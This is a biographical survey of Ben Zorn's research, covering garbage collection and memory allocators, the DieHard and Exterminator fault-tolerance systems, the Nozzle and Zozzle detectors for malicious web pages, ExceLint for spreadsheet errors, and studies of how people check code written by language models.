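# Benjamin Zorn: career and research, from memory management to the reliability of AI software

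## Career and early research, from Berkeley to Microsoft

Benjamin G. Zorn, usually called Ben Zorn, is an American computer scientist at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington. He works on programming languages and the software that supports programs as they run. His early research measured how programs use memory. He later worked on keeping faulty programs running and catching malicious ones, and more recently he has studied how people can check AI-written code and how to build dependable software on AI. He has done nearly all of this work with others, first with fellow students and teachers at Berkeley, then with his own students, and later with colleagues at Microsoft and at universities.

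The heap is the region of memory where a running program stores data whose size or lifetime isn't known in advance. Each piece of this data is called an object. A memory allocator is the code that hands out pieces of the heap and takes them back. In a language such as C, the programmer must write the instruction to free each piece. Garbage collection automatically recovers heap memory that the program can no longer reach. A memory error is a fault such as writing past the end of an object or using an object after the program has freed it.

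Zorn's recent work involves language models and prompts. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and code and generates more of either. A prompt is the text a person or program gives the model, including any fixed instructions a developer wrote beforehand.

### Education and posts

Zorn earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 1982, then a master's degree in 1984 and a PhD in December 1989 from the University of California, Berkeley. Paul Hilfinger advised both Berkeley theses. *Vita* (Zorn, 2016) dates the later steps to the month and is the most exact record of the years up to 2016.

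At Berkeley he joined SPUR, a project to build a multiprocessor workstation, and helped design and implement SPUR Lisp, its version of the Lisp programming language. From December 1985 he also taught courses for Franz Incorporated, a Lisp company. His thesis problem came from his work on SPUR, and Franz let him use its commercial Lisp system for the experiments.

He became an assistant professor at the University of Colorado at Boulder in January 1990 and an associate professor in August 1996. He received tenure with the promotion, according to *Ben Zorn*, a short biography from NITRD, the US government's program for networking and computing research. His Microsoft Research profile lists him as an associate professor from 1990 to 1998, a simplification, since he was an assistant professor for the first six and a half years.

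In August 1998 Zorn moved to Microsoft Research as a senior researcher. He formally remained a professor at Colorado until June 1999, when he became an adjoint associate professor there. Microsoft made him a principal researcher in January 2006. From January 2012 he co-managed the Research in Software Engineering group (RiSE), which then had more than 30 researchers and developers. He has since left that role and is now a Partner Researcher. The date of that promotion is not public, but it must be after January 2018, when Microsoft's notice for a podcast episode still described him as a principal researcher and co-director of RiSE.

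At Microsoft, Zorn collaborated for many years with Emery Berger, with whom he developed the error-tolerant memory allocator DieHard, and later turned to AI. He formed the research habits behind that work earlier, and they are easiest to see in his thesis.

### The thesis: a fair race between garbage collectors

In *Comparative Performance Evaluation of Garbage Collection Algorithms*, Zorn (1989) called two kinds of mistake in manual memory management "very common and insidious". The first is the memory leak, in which the programmer forgets to release objects and a long-running program slowly fills its memory until it fails. The second is releasing an object that another part of the program still uses. The allocator then reuses that memory for a new object, so two objects share one location, and the program may crash much later, in a place with no obvious connection to the mistake. Zorn cited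 an estimate that developers working in the language Mesa spent 40% of their time on memory management and related bugs.

Garbage collection removes this burden but takes extra time and memory. The thesis is mainly about two of the several ways to do it.

John McCarthy proposed mark-and-sweep, the original garbage collection method, in 1960. The collector starts from the data the program is directly using, follows every reference from object to object, and marks whatever it reaches. It then sweeps through the heap and recovers everything unmarked. The drawback is that the sweep takes time proportional to the size of the whole heap, even when little of it is in use.

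Copying collection followed about a decade later. It splits the heap into two halves and lets the program use one. When that half is full, the collector copies the reachable objects into the other half, packs them side by side, and abandons the rest. The work depends only on the amount of reachable data, but half of the heap is always empty.

By the 1980s most implementers preferred copying collectors and had begun to add generations to them. A generational collector groups objects by age and mostly collects the youngest group, since most objects become garbage soon after the program creates them. Zorn observed that generations would also help mark-and-sweep, and would remove most of the case against it, because the collector would sweep only a small region at a time.

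This was hard to check because building two very different collectors into a real Lisp system took so long that hardly anyone did it, and mathematical models were based on programs far more regular than real ones. Zorn wrote a simulator, MARS, and attached it to Franz's Common Lisp. As a real program ran, the Lisp system reported to MARS each time the program created, used or dropped an object. MARS kept its own "shadow" picture of memory and worked out where, under a given collector, each object would have been and how much work each step would have taken. Zorn could therefore test each collector in turn on the same program.

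Zorn tested garbage collectors on eight large Lisp programs and found that generational mark-and-sweep used about 5% more processor time than copying but needed 30–40% less physical memory for the same rate of page faults. (A page fault delays a program while the machine retrieves data it had moved to disk.) He also tested incremental collection, which copies a few objects at a time to avoid noticeable pauses. It added 30–60% to processor time on ordinary hardware because the program has to check every reference it loads.

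In *Comparing Mark-and-sweep and Stop-and-copy Garbage Collection*, Zorn (1990) repeated the main comparison with four of the programs, including a Lisp compiler and a theorem prover. Here the extra processor time was 3–6%, and the memory saving was smaller than in the thesis, at 20% on average and up to 40%.

The paper's explanation is more useful than its exact figures. Mark-and-sweep spends more time on each new object. Allocation alone added about 8% to running time, against 4% under copying, and sweeping added up to 5% more. Copying an object takes slightly longer than marking it. Defenders of copying had argued that this extra time would vanish on machines with enough memory, since nearly everything would be garbage by the time of a collection. But in every program Zorn tested, a significant share of objects lived until the end of the run, so there was always something to copy. Copying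 also doubles the space taken up by the youngest generation, which has to fit in physical memory for the program to run well.

The simulation's percentages for running time are rough, because Zorn estimated the length of each program as eight times the number of its heap references, but the ranking of copying and mark-and-sweep does not depend on that estimate. He also favored copying, against his own conclusion, by assuming that a copying collector could record the age of every object without using extra memory, while giving mark-and-sweep a crude rule that moved whole generations at once. Because of that rule, mark-and-sweep sometimes lost its advantage in memory when collections were very frequent.

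In *copying vs. mark-sweep gc's; more gc biblio; funny*, a 1992 post to an online forum on compilers, Paul Wilson credited Zorn with "a very important point", that mark-and-sweep garbage collection need not be much less efficient than copying.

### Colorado: from measuring programs to predicting them

Zorn's thesis compared garbage collectors with each other. He then studied the overhead of garbage collection in C compared with freeing memory by hand, as C programmers normally do. Nothing in a C program's memory shows whether a value is an address or an ordinary number, so a conservative collector keeps any object that a value might point to.

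Zorn's *The Measured Cost of Conservative Garbage Collection* (1992), a Colorado technical report that appeared in a journal in July 1993, compared a widely used conservative collector, by Hans Boehm, Alan Demers and Mark Weiser, with ordinary manual allocation. The collector was competitive in processor time and occasionally faster. It almost always used more memory, though the difference ranged from 21% less to 228% more depending on the program and the allocator. For C programmers, speed was therefore no strong reason to avoid the collector, but memory use could be.

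David Barrett, one of Zorn's doctoral students, worked with him on improving manual memory allocation. If most objects are short-lived, an allocator could place those objects together in a small area of memory and reuse it quickly, but this requires identifying them when the program requests the memory. Barrett and Zorn (1993) predicted which objects would be short-lived from the origin of each request. Objects created at the same point in a program's code tend to live for similar lengths of time, so a record of earlier runs can guide predictions in later ones. In C, many parts of a program may request memory through one shared routine, so the predictor also needs the calling context, the chain of function calls that led to the request.

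Snodgrass (1999) reviewed *Using Lifetime Predictors to Improve Memory Allocation Performance* and found the analysis "first rate" and the simulation careful. His only complaint was that Barrett and Zorn had not built a working allocator, which left the results "somewhat preliminary". This criticism is fair, and it applies to much of Zorn's work from this period, including his thesis. Simulation made the comparisons possible, but it does not test an allocator on a real workload.

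In 1996 Cohn and Singh, who was Zorn's colleague at Colorado, improved on the predictor by applying decision trees to the same programs, with significantly better results. A decision tree is a machine-learning method that reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, and here the features of a request to test were selected automatically. The idea was still in use in 2024, when McKinley, Raffel and colleagues described a C++ allocator that predicts lifetimes from the same sort of evidence, the chain of calls at the time of allocation, using a learned model that treats the chain like a sentence in a natural language.

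By then Zorn had himself made early use of machine learning on a different problem, static branch prediction. Programs are full of branches, points at which the next instruction depends on some condition. A fast processor predicts which way a branch will go before the condition is known, starts on the instructions that follow, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Static branch prediction means making the prediction before the program runs, so that the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can take it into account.

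A compiler can predict which way a program's branches will go by using recorded runs of that program or rules of thumb written by an expert. Brad Calder, Dirk Grunwald, Donald Lindsay, James Martin, Michael Mozer and Zorn proposed another method in *Corpus-based Static Branch Prediction*, presented in 1995 at PLDI, a leading conference on programming language design and implementation. They learned from a body of existing programs how different kinds of branches tend to behave, then used the results to predict branches in other programs. With this method, nobody has to run the new program first or think up the rules. The 1997 journal version, *Evidence-based Static Branch Prediction using Machine Learning*, added Michael Jones as an author.

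Several of his students also worked on prediction. Martin Burtscher's 2000 thesis was about predicting the value that a processor will fetch from memory before it arrives, and Matthew Seidl's, from the same year, was about placing heap objects according to how a program will use them. The publications from Colorado also cover a completely visual programming language and robots that people could operate over the web. The National Science Foundation and computer makers funded the research. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, gave Grunwald and Zorn $283,466 in 1994 to speed up commercial C++ programs.

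### Fellowships, awards and offices

On January 22, 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society in the field, announced that Zorn was one of 55 new Fellows in the class of 2024 (ACM, 2025). The citation is for contributions to programming language systems and lists "run-time performance, security, and usability in programming". Run-time performance fits his research at Berkeley and Colorado, while security and usability belong mostly to his years at Microsoft.

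The American Association for the Advancement of Science elected Zorn a Fellow in its class of 2023. In the Computing Research Association (CRA) announcement, Zorn said the election recognized both research and professional service, and he gave much of the credit to the people he had worked with.

Zorn received a third honor, the 2021 Distinguished Service Award of SIGPLAN, ACM's programming languages group, solely for service. On its *News & features* page, Microsoft Research attributes the award to his many years of work for the programming language community "in many capacities", and also mentions his mentoring of colleagues and visiting students. According to his own record, he was program chair of the PLDI conference in 1999, in charge of choosing the papers, and its general chair in 2010. He sat on SIGPLAN's executive committee from 1997 to 1999 and again from 2007 to 2012, and was an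 associate editor of ACM's journal on programming languages from 2000 to 2007.

Individual papers have won prizes too, most notably a study of custom memory allocators by Berger, Zorn and Kathryn McKinley. In 2012 it won the award for the most influential paper from OOPSLA 2002, a conference on object-oriented programming.

Zorn also held roles beyond programming languages. He served on the council of the Computing Community Consortium, a CRA committee, from 2014 to 2020, and co-chaired its task force on computing in the physical world from 2015. He then founded another CRA committee, CRA-Industry, with Vivek Sarkar. It was founded in 2020 according to NITRD, but in 2021 according to CRA and Zorn's Microsoft profile. Perhaps planning began in 2020 and the committee started work in 2021.

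Zorn was one of its first co-chairs, but it is less clear whether he still is. The profile lists him as "currently" co-chair, and *Ben Zorn*, a Microsoft Research page of his professional activities, gives the term as "2020-present". That page is weak evidence that he still holds the post, because it also lists as continuing his seat on an ACM award committee and his chairmanship of a conference steering committee, which ended in 2014 and 2013 respectively, according to his vita.

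## Memory allocation, fault tolerance and malware detection at Microsoft

Zorn began working with Emery Berger while Berger was a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin and an intern at Microsoft Research. Kathryn McKinley supervised Berger's thesis, *Memory Management for High-Performance Applications* (Berger, 2002), and Zorn sat on the committee. Berger thanked him in it as a "de facto co-advisor". In *Composing High-Performance Memory Allocators*, Berger, Zorn and McKinley (2001) had looked for a way to get the speed of a hand-written allocator without writing one from scratch. Berger moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst after his doctorate, and he and Zorn were still writing together in 2024, when they published an essay on AI software.

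### When a hand-written allocator is worth the trouble

Programmers sometimes replace the general-purpose memory allocator with a custom one, designed for a single program, to make that program faster. Books on C++ recommended this, and programs such as the Apache web server and the GCC compiler did it. In *Reconsidering Custom Memory Allocation* (2002), Berger, Zorn and McKinley tested whether it worked. They took eight programs with custom allocators, including Apache, GCC and an English parser, sent the same memory requests to general-purpose allocators instead, and compared the running times.

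The programmers had been right that memory operations were slowing their programs. With the standard Windows XP allocator, the eight programs spent an average of 16% of their running time on memory operations, and one spent about 40%. Two ran more than 60% slower than with their own allocators. But the Windows allocator was slow, and when Berger and colleagues replaced it with a better one by Doug Lea, six of the eight programs ran about as fast as with custom code (less than 2% slower on average). They advised most programmers to use Lea's allocator instead of writing their own.

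Both exceptions used regions. A region allocator takes a large block of memory and hands it out from one end to the other by moving a pointer forward. The program can't free a single object, only the whole region. This makes allocating and freeing memory very fast, and regions improved performance by up to 44%. They also suit programs such as Apache, which gives each connection its own region and frees everything in it with one instruction when the connection ends. But one object still in use keeps the entire region in memory, which Berger and colleagues found could increase memory consumption by up to 230%.

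They proposed a hybrid, the "reap", that works like a region until the program frees an individual object. It then adds the freed space to an ordinary heap and allocates from that heap until it runs out, after which it works like a region again. This requires a small header on every object. The two programs that had benefited from regions ran less than 8% slower with reaps than with their original regions.

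Zorn had earlier studied custom allocators in four programs. He found gains of only 2–7% in three of them, and in the fourth the custom allocator did worse than most general allocators. The 2002 paper partly corrects that result, because none of the four programs used regions.

The paper won its award in 2012. *Reconsidering "Reconsidering Custom Memory Allocation"* (van Kempen and Berger, 2026) repeated the experiment with five of the original programs and three new tests from the Clang compiler and the graphics program Blender. The main conclusion held, as regions were still the only custom method that clearly helped, but the gain had shrunk to 15% at most. One reason is that general-purpose allocators have improved. The best of those tested was mimalloc, which Zorn had presented with Daan Leijen and Leonardo de Moura in 2019. Microsoft offers it as an open-source replacement for C's standard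 allocation functions, for services that may run hundreds of threads.

van Kempen and Berger also found a flaw in the original method. Every test had started with an empty heap, where a general-purpose allocator can easily place new objects side by side. In a program that has run for a long time, the free space lies scattered in small gaps. When they created such gaps on purpose, some programs took twice as long with the default Linux allocator and up to 27% longer with mimalloc, while programs that used regions for all their objects hardly slowed down.

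### DieHard: surviving memory errors

Besides speed, C and C++ had a problem with memory errors. A program can write past the end of an object (a buffer overflow), use an object it has already freed (through a dangling pointer), free the same object twice, or read memory before putting anything in it. Special compilers could catch many of these errors, but only by stopping the program. Other systems kept the program running by discarding bad writes and inventing values for bad reads, but they could not guarantee correct results.

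Berger and Zorn's *DieHard*, presented at PLDI in 2006, describes a memory allocator that uses a finite heap and random numbers to approximate an infinite heap. In an infinite heap, objects could be infinitely far apart, so an overflow would never reach another object, and the allocator would never have to reuse memory, so freeing an object too early would do no harm.

It works as follows:

1. DieHard reserves a heap M times larger than the program needs, with M at least 2. It divides the heap into twelve sections, each for objects of one size, from 8 bytes to 16 kilobytes, and lets no section become more than 1/M full.
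2. When the program requests memory, DieHard rounds the size up to the nearest power of two and picks a slot at random in the matching section. If the slot is taken, it picks again. With M = 2 this takes two tries on average, even when the section is as full as it may get.
3. It keeps its own records away from the objects, so an overflow from one object can't corrupt them. Many allocators store such records right beside each object.
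4. When the program frees an object, DieHard checks that the address is the start of a slot and that the slot is in use. If not, it ignores the request, so freeing something twice has no effect.

Random placement leaves gaps between objects, so an overflow will often land in unused memory. It also makes it unlikely that a new object will soon take the place of one that the program freed too early.

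For more protection, the user can run several copies of the program at once. Each copy receives the same input but has a different random memory layout, so the same error damages different data in each. DieHard collects each copy's output in pieces of up to 4 kilobytes and compares them. If the copies disagree, it passes on a version that at least two share and shuts down the others. In this mode it also fills each copy's memory with different random values. If the program reads memory it never set, every copy will tend to produce different output, and DieHard then stops the program.

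Berger and Zorn gave a formula for the chance that an overflow overwrites no live data in at least one copy:

P = 1 − [1 − (F/H)^O]^k

H is the maximum size of the heap, and F is the amount of it that is free. O is the length of the overflow in objects, so 9 bytes written over 8-byte objects count as two. k is the number of copies, which can be any number except 2, because a vote can't determine which of two disagreeing copies is correct.

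In the formula, F/H is the chance that one object's worth of stray data lands on free space, and (F/H)^O is the chance that all of it does. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of damage in one copy. Raising that to the power k gives the chance of damage in every copy, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one copy is undamaged.

If a heap is one-eighth full and an overflow is one object long, F/H is 7/8, so a single copy escapes damage 87.5% of the time. With three copies, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1/8)³, or 99.8%. But DieHard's default settings allow the heap to become half full, which lowers the chances to 50% for one copy and 87.5% for three.

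The formula also slightly overstates how well the voting system works. It counts a success if at least one copy escapes, which is enough if the damaged copies crash. If they keep running and produce different wrong answers, two good copies are needed to win the vote. In the one-eighth case, the chance that at least two of three copies escape is about 96%.

Protection against dangling pointers is stronger for small objects. With one copy and the default settings, an 8-byte object freed 10,000 allocations too early has a better than 99.5% chance of surviving intact.

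Berger and Zorn tested DieHard by adding errors to a program called espresso. When they made it free half of its objects ten allocations too early, it failed in all ten runs with the ordinary allocator but worked in nine of ten with DieHard. When they made 1% of its memory requests too small, so that it wrote past the end of those objects, it failed every time with the ordinary allocator and never with DieHard. They also tested a real bug in Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages. An input that triggered the bug crashed Squid under both the ordinary allocator and the conservative garbage collector that Zorn had measured at Colorado, but did no harm under DieHard.

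#### What it costs and what it misses

On Linux, DieHard slowed a standard set of general programs by an average of 12% in the paper's detailed results, though the overview gives 8%. One of those programs took more than twice as long because DieHard had scattered its data across too many parts of memory. Programs that allocate heavily ran 40% slower on average, compared with 26% with the garbage collector. On Windows XP, the same programs showed no average slowdown, which again reflects how slow the Windows allocator was. Running sixteen copies on a machine with sixteen processors took about 50% longer than running one.

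The memory overhead is harder to express as a single number. The heap must be at least twice as large as necessary, rounding up can nearly double the size of an object, and every extra copy of the program needs its own heap. A program that used objects of only one size might have to reserve 24 times the space it needed, though most of that would be unused addresses rather than physical memory. The first version also required the maximum heap size to be specified in advance. In a later *DieHard* paper, Berger and Zorn (2007) removed this requirement with a heap that grows with the program.

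DieHard didn't protect the stack, the area of memory that holds functions' working data, and it couldn't stop an overflow from one field of an object into the next. When it ran only one copy of a program, it couldn't detect reads of uninitialized memory. The version that ran several copies suited only simple commands that read input and write output. It couldn't handle programs that use the network, change files or respond to a user, and one copy stuck in an endless loop would hang the rest.

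The alternative is a memory-safe language, which prevents such errors or always catches them. In 2006 a C programmer could switch to a safer dialect such as Cyclone, or use CCured, which adds checks to C programs. Both needed the source code and usually some rewriting by hand, and both stopped the program at an overflow. DieHard needed no source code and could often keep the program running, but its protection was only probabilistic. For new software, the certainty of a safe language is worth more. DieHard makes most sense for the large amount of old C and C++ code that nobody will rewrite.

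ACM's programming languages group gave the paper its Most Influential PLDI Paper Award in 2016, ten years after publication (Douglas, 2016, *2006's Most Influential PLDI Paper Award Goes To…*). In *DIEHARDER*, a talk about a more secure successor, Novark and Berger (2011) called DieHard the "direct inspiration" for the Fault-Tolerant Heap in Windows 7. Berger co-wrote DieHard, so this account comes from one of its inventors rather than from Microsoft.

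### Exterminator: finding the error and patching it

DieHard does not fix the bug, so the same risk remains on every run. Fixing such bugs by hand was slow, and by one estimate from the time, companies took an average of 28 days to release a patch for a critical memory error that attackers could exploit remotely. *Exterminator*, first presented by Novark, Berger and Zorn in 2007, used DieHard's random layouts to find memory errors and correct them automatically.

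Exterminator fills freed memory with a random value, known as a canary. If the value later changes, the program has written where it shouldn't. Exterminator then saves an image of the whole heap, runs the program again with a different random layout, and saves another. It numbers objects in the order the program creates them, so it can recognize the same object in each image even though it has moved.

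The pattern of damage shows which error occurred. If the same freed object has the same damage in every image, the program is probably still writing to it through a dangling pointer. An overflow damages different objects in each image, because the neighbors change, but always at the same distance from the object that caused it. Exterminator therefore looks for an object that lies at the same distance from the damage in every image. For a heap of H objects and k images, the number of objects that would fit by chance is 1/(H − 1)^(k−2) on average, which is one with two images and almost none with three.

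The patch corrects memory errors without changing the program's code. For an overflow, Exterminator adds enough padding to every object created at the same point in the program as the one that overflowed. For a dangling pointer, it delays freeing the memory. It identifies points in the program by the chain of function calls that led to them, much as Barrett and Zorn's lifetime predictor had done in 1993. Exterminator can load a patch while the program is running, and users can merge their patches, so a patch made after one user's crash can protect the others.

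In tests with 30 artificial overflows, three images were always enough to find and correct the error. Comparing images worked for only four of ten dangling-pointer errors, because the program often read the freed object without writing to it and so left no damage to find. A second method solved all ten. It fills freed objects with canaries half of the time, at random, and looks for statistical links between those choices and later crashes. This took 22 to 34 runs per error, but the runs didn't need to be identical, so the method could work during ordinary use of a program.

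Exterminator fixed the Squid bug after three runs by adding 6 bytes of padding. For a known overflow in the Mozilla web browser, it needed 23 runs when the user went straight to the page that triggered the bug, and 34 when the user browsed other pages first. It slowed programs by 25% on average, but by only 7% for the general set. Novark and colleagues excluded some errors, including reads of unset memory and writes before the start of an object. A bug that destroys most of the heap also destroys the evidence needed to diagnose it.

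### Nozzle and Zozzle: catching malicious web pages

Random layouts also hinder attackers, who can no longer predict where in memory their code will be. They responded with heap spraying, in which a malicious web page uses JavaScript to fill the browser's heap with thousands of copies of the attack code. The page then exploits a memory error to make the browser jump to an address in the heap, with a good chance of hitting a copy. Each copy starts with a long "sled" of harmless instructions that lead to the attack code, so a jump to almost any part of the copy will work.

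*NOZZLE* (Ratanaworabhan, Livshits and Zorn, 2009) described the first detector for these attacks. Nozzle inspects the objects in the browser's heap while a page runs and treats each one as if it were machine code. Finding possible instructions in an object is weak evidence of an attack, since about 80% of the objects in Firefox contain bytes that a processor could read as instructions. Nozzle therefore traces where execution would go from each starting point. If jumps to most parts of an object end up in the same place, it probably contains a sled.

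For each block of instructions in an object, Nozzle adds up the bytes in the other blocks from which execution could reach it. The highest total is the object's "attack surface". About 1% of harmless objects still look suspicious by this measure, too many to raise an alarm for each. So Nozzle adds up the attack surface of all objects and divides it by the size of the heap. It warns the user only if this share is above a set threshold and the total is above 5 megabytes. Zorn told Chang in *Nozzle*, an article for Microsoft, "We take advantage of the very scheme attackers depend on for exploitation". A spray rarely works with only a few objects, so attackers need many, and thousands are easy to see.

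Among 150 popular websites, the share was mostly around 6% and never above 12%, while in the attacks it was at least 73%. Nozzle caught all 12 published attacks and all 2,000 that the researchers generated, with no false alarms on the 150 sites. A sample of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of 1 or 2%, and the researchers loaded only the first page of each site. The gap between 12% and 73% is better evidence that Nozzle can distinguish attacks from ordinary sites than the absence of false alarms is.

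Checking every object made the browser 2 to 14 times slower. Checking one in twenty, on a second processor core, reduced the average slowdown to 6.4% and still caught every attack. When Nozzle checked only one in a hundred, it missed half of the published attacks, some of which used a few very large objects. An attacker who knew about Nozzle could try to stay below the threshold, or change an object after the check. Zorn and Livshits recommended Nozzle as one defense among several.

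Zozzle inspects the JavaScript code instead of the heap. According to the project report *Zozzle*, it uses the code's syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the program are nested. A feature might be a piece of text and its place in the tree, such as inside a loop. A Bayesian classifier learns from examples how strongly each feature indicates malicious or harmless code, then combines this evidence to classify the code as one or the other.

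*ZOZZLE* (Curtsinger, Livshits and colleagues, 2011), which Zorn co-wrote, reported a false alarm rate of 0.0003%, less than one in a quarter of a million, and a speed of more than a megabyte of code per second. The low rate matters because the team also wanted to scan the web and keep malicious pages out of search results (Livshits, Zorn and colleagues, 2012, *Finding Malware on a Web Scale*). Even at 0.0003%, a scan of a billion scripts would wrongly flag about 3,000. Nozzle looks for something that every heap spray must do, however the attacker disguises the script. Zozzle needs much less computation and isn't limited to heap sprays, but it depends on new attacks resembling the ones it learned from.

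### Flikker: letting unimportant data decay

DieHard and Exterminator are designed to limit the harm when errors happen. In *Flikker: Saving DRAM Refresh-power through Critical Data Partitioning* (2011), Song Liu, Karthik Pattabiraman, Thomas Moscibroda and Zorn allowed errors on purpose. A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware must keep refreshing it, which uses power even when the machine is idle. Flikker separates critical data from the rest and refreshes the rest less often to save power. Some of those less important bits will be corrupted, but a wrong pixel in a video, for instance, does far less harm than a wrong memory address.

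Samurai, a 2008 system by Pattabiraman, Vinod Grover and Zorn, had already treated critical data differently from other data, to protect it in unsafe languages. Microsoft calls the Flikker paper one of the first in approximate computing, which gives up some accuracy to save energy or time. Zorn helped organize workshops on the subject each year from 2014 to 2016.

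## Helping people check code written by AI

In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast interview, *How Programming Languages Quietly Run the World with Dr. Ben Zorn*, Zorn called spreadsheets the most important programming language in the world "by numbers", because they have hundreds of millions of users. A spreadsheet is a program, though most people don't think of it as one. It combines data, code that computes on the data, and a display of the result, and it can have bugs like any other program. Zorn's example was the "London Whale", a JP Morgan trader who relied on a faulty spreadsheet. The bank lost about $2 billion in 2012, partly because of that error.

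Much of Zorn's work on checking code focused on spreadsheets, first on formulas that people write themselves and later on code that a language model writes for them.

### ExceLint: finding the odd formula out

People usually build a spreadsheet by writing a formula once and copying it down a column or across a row. If a reference in one copy is wrong, the cell still shows a plausible number. *ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) describes an Excel add-in that finds such errors without guidance from the user. It relies on people's habit of arranging related formulas in rectangles. In the spreadsheets the researchers tested, an average of 87% of formula regions were rectangular.

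ExceLint works in four steps:

1. It records where each formula gets its data, as distances from the formula's own cell. A formula in C1 that adds A1 and B1 refers to the cells two columns and one column to its left. A copy in C2 has different text (A2 and B2) but the same distances.
2. It adds up the distances to make a short "fingerprint". A formula in C10 that sums C5 to C9 refers to cells 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 rows above it, so the row part of its fingerprint is −15. A formula in D10 that sums D5 to D9 has the same fingerprint.
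3. It cuts the sheet into rectangles in which all cells have the same fingerprint, and at each step chooses the cut that leaves the simplest layout.
4. It compares formulas with the rectangles beside them and works out whether changing them to match would make the layout simpler. It then shows the user the most likely errors one at a time, with the suspect cells in red and the neighbors they fail to match in green.

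The measure of simplicity is normalized Shannon entropy:

η = −Σ p log p / log n

Here p is the share of cells in each group with the same fingerprint, and n is the total number of cells. If all the cells match, η is zero. For a column of six formulas on its own, η is about 0.25 if one formula differs from the other five, and about 0.39 if the column has two matching groups of three. Making all six formulas match would reduce either figure to zero, but ExceLint rates the first column as more likely to contain an error. It gives priority to fixes that cause a small drop in entropy and to formulas that are nearly the same as their neighbors, because a large difference usually means the author wanted two different calculations.

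A formula that differs from its neighbors is sometimes the correct one. In one of the test spreadsheets, a timesheet, the first row's total covers four weeks of hours, while the totals in the five rows below it leave out the fourth week. The first row is correct, so a user who changed it to match the others would make the whole column wrong.

The same thing happened with the spreadsheet that the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff used for a 2010 paper on government debt and growth. Some of its formulas left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. ExceLint found the inconsistency but marked the correct formulas as wrong because there were fewer of them. It can show that two groups of formulas are inconsistent, but a person has to decide which group is right.

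#### How accurate it is

Barowy and colleagues tested ExceLint on 70 spreadsheets and reported a median precision and recall of 100%, but mean precision was 64.1% and mean recall was 62.1%. Precision is the share of flagged cells that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the tool flags.

Even the mean precision flatters the tool. It is an average over spreadsheets, and any spreadsheet in which ExceLint flagged nothing counted as 100% precise. That was the case for 33 of the 70, and 11 of those 33 did contain errors. Over the whole set, ExceLint was right 89 times and wrong 223 times, so fewer than three in ten of its warnings were real errors. This was still far better than CUSTODES, the leading earlier tool, which was right 52 times and wrong 1,816 times. (CUSTODES looks for suspicious patterns, which are not always errors.)

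Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many errors a real spreadsheet contains. The researchers spent about 34 hours looking for errors with the help of ExceLint's own colored map of the sheet, and found 397. They accepted that the true recall was probably lower than their figure. The fingerprint ignores what a formula does with its data, so it can't distinguish a sum from an average of the same cells. But ExceLint took a median of 5 seconds per spreadsheet, and checking a few false alarms is much quicker than reading every formula.

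### Is programming with AI a new kind of programming?

By 2022 language models could write formulas and whole programs from a description in English, and GitHub Copilot was offering their suggestions inside programmers' editors. In *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (2022), Advait Sarkar, Andrew Gordon, Carina Negreanu, Christian Poelitz, Sruti Srinivasa Ragavan and Zorn compared programming with such models to three familiar activities, using programmers' published accounts and earlier usability studies.

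The first comparison is with searching the web for code to adapt, which programmers have long done. Whether they search or use a model, they describe what they want and judge what they get. A model's suggestion fits the user's own program better, but it lacks the information a web page usually gives about where the code came from and what other programmers thought of it.

A language model also resembles a compiler, since both turn a higher-level description into more detailed code. A compiler follows exact rules, so programmers rarely need to read its output, but they do need to read a model's code because English is ambiguous and the model may misinterpret it.

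GitHub advertised Copilot as an "AI pair programmer". In pair programming, one person types code while another reviews it, and they regularly swap roles and discuss the work. A programmer using Copilot did most of the reviewing and had no real partner to discuss the code with.

Sarkar and colleagues concluded that programming with a language model is a distinct way of programming, in which people write less code and spend more effort describing the task and checking the result. This is hardest for people who can't read code. They still have to break a problem into parts, say precisely what they want, and decide whether the answer is right. In an earlier study of GridBook, a spreadsheet system that accepted requests in English, users could see both the formula and its result but mostly just looked over the result. If a model gives the answer without a formula, users have even less to check.

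The paper also named a more specific difficulty, "abstraction matching", which means finding words at the level of detail that the system can reliably turn into the right code. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) explained that language models accept many more phrasings than older systems did, which makes it harder to learn which ones work. A language model may interpret a request in a way the user can't see, whereas an older system would often have failed to interpret it at all.

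### Turning code back into plain steps

Liu, Zorn and colleagues built an Excel add-in to help with this. The user types a request, and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, turns it into a short Python program. The add-in runs the program and shows the result but not the code. Instead, it translates the code into numbered steps in plain English, which the user can edit and send back as a new request.

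Suppose a table lists astronauts, their total hours in space, and a comma-separated list of their missions. The user asks for each astronaut's average mission length. Codex divides the hours by the number of times "STS", the label for a Space Shuttle mission, appears in the list. This leaves an empty cell for anyone who never flew on the Shuttle. One step reads "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions", so the user can see the mistake without knowing Python. The user then changes the step to count the commas and add one.

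The add-in produces the steps by analyzing the program and using a fixed phrase for each operation, rather than having a language model explain the code, so the steps describe what the code does. The steps also have to work as instructions, and the system was less reliable at this. When the researchers sent them back to Codex unchanged, the new program gave the same output only about 85% of the time.

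#### The experiment

Twenty-four people took part, twelve using this add-in and twelve using a comparison version. The comparison version used the same model, but in place of the translated steps it encouraged users to follow established advice: break the task into steps, specify the form of the result, and avoid terms that need background knowledge. This was a harder test for the add-in than a comparison with users who had no help.

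Each person had three tasks, with tables of about 25 rows. They had to count the Super Bowls won by the city of New Orleans, calculate the astronauts' average mission lengths, and find houses that met three conditions.

Everyone completed every task. The group with translated steps took an average of 32 minutes 38 seconds and the other group took 27 minutes 51 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in number of requests, usability ratings or reported mental effort.

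The groups did differ in how they recovered from mistakes. In the Super Bowl task, Codex sometimes counted games played in New Orleans instead of games won by the city's team. One participant immediately saw "Host City" in the steps and told the system to use the "Winner" column. In the houses task, Codex often checked only one or two of the three conditions. People who could see the steps were more likely to recognize this as a partial answer and build on it. Across all three tasks, they moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. In interviews, they also said they felt more confident and had learned which words worked with the system.

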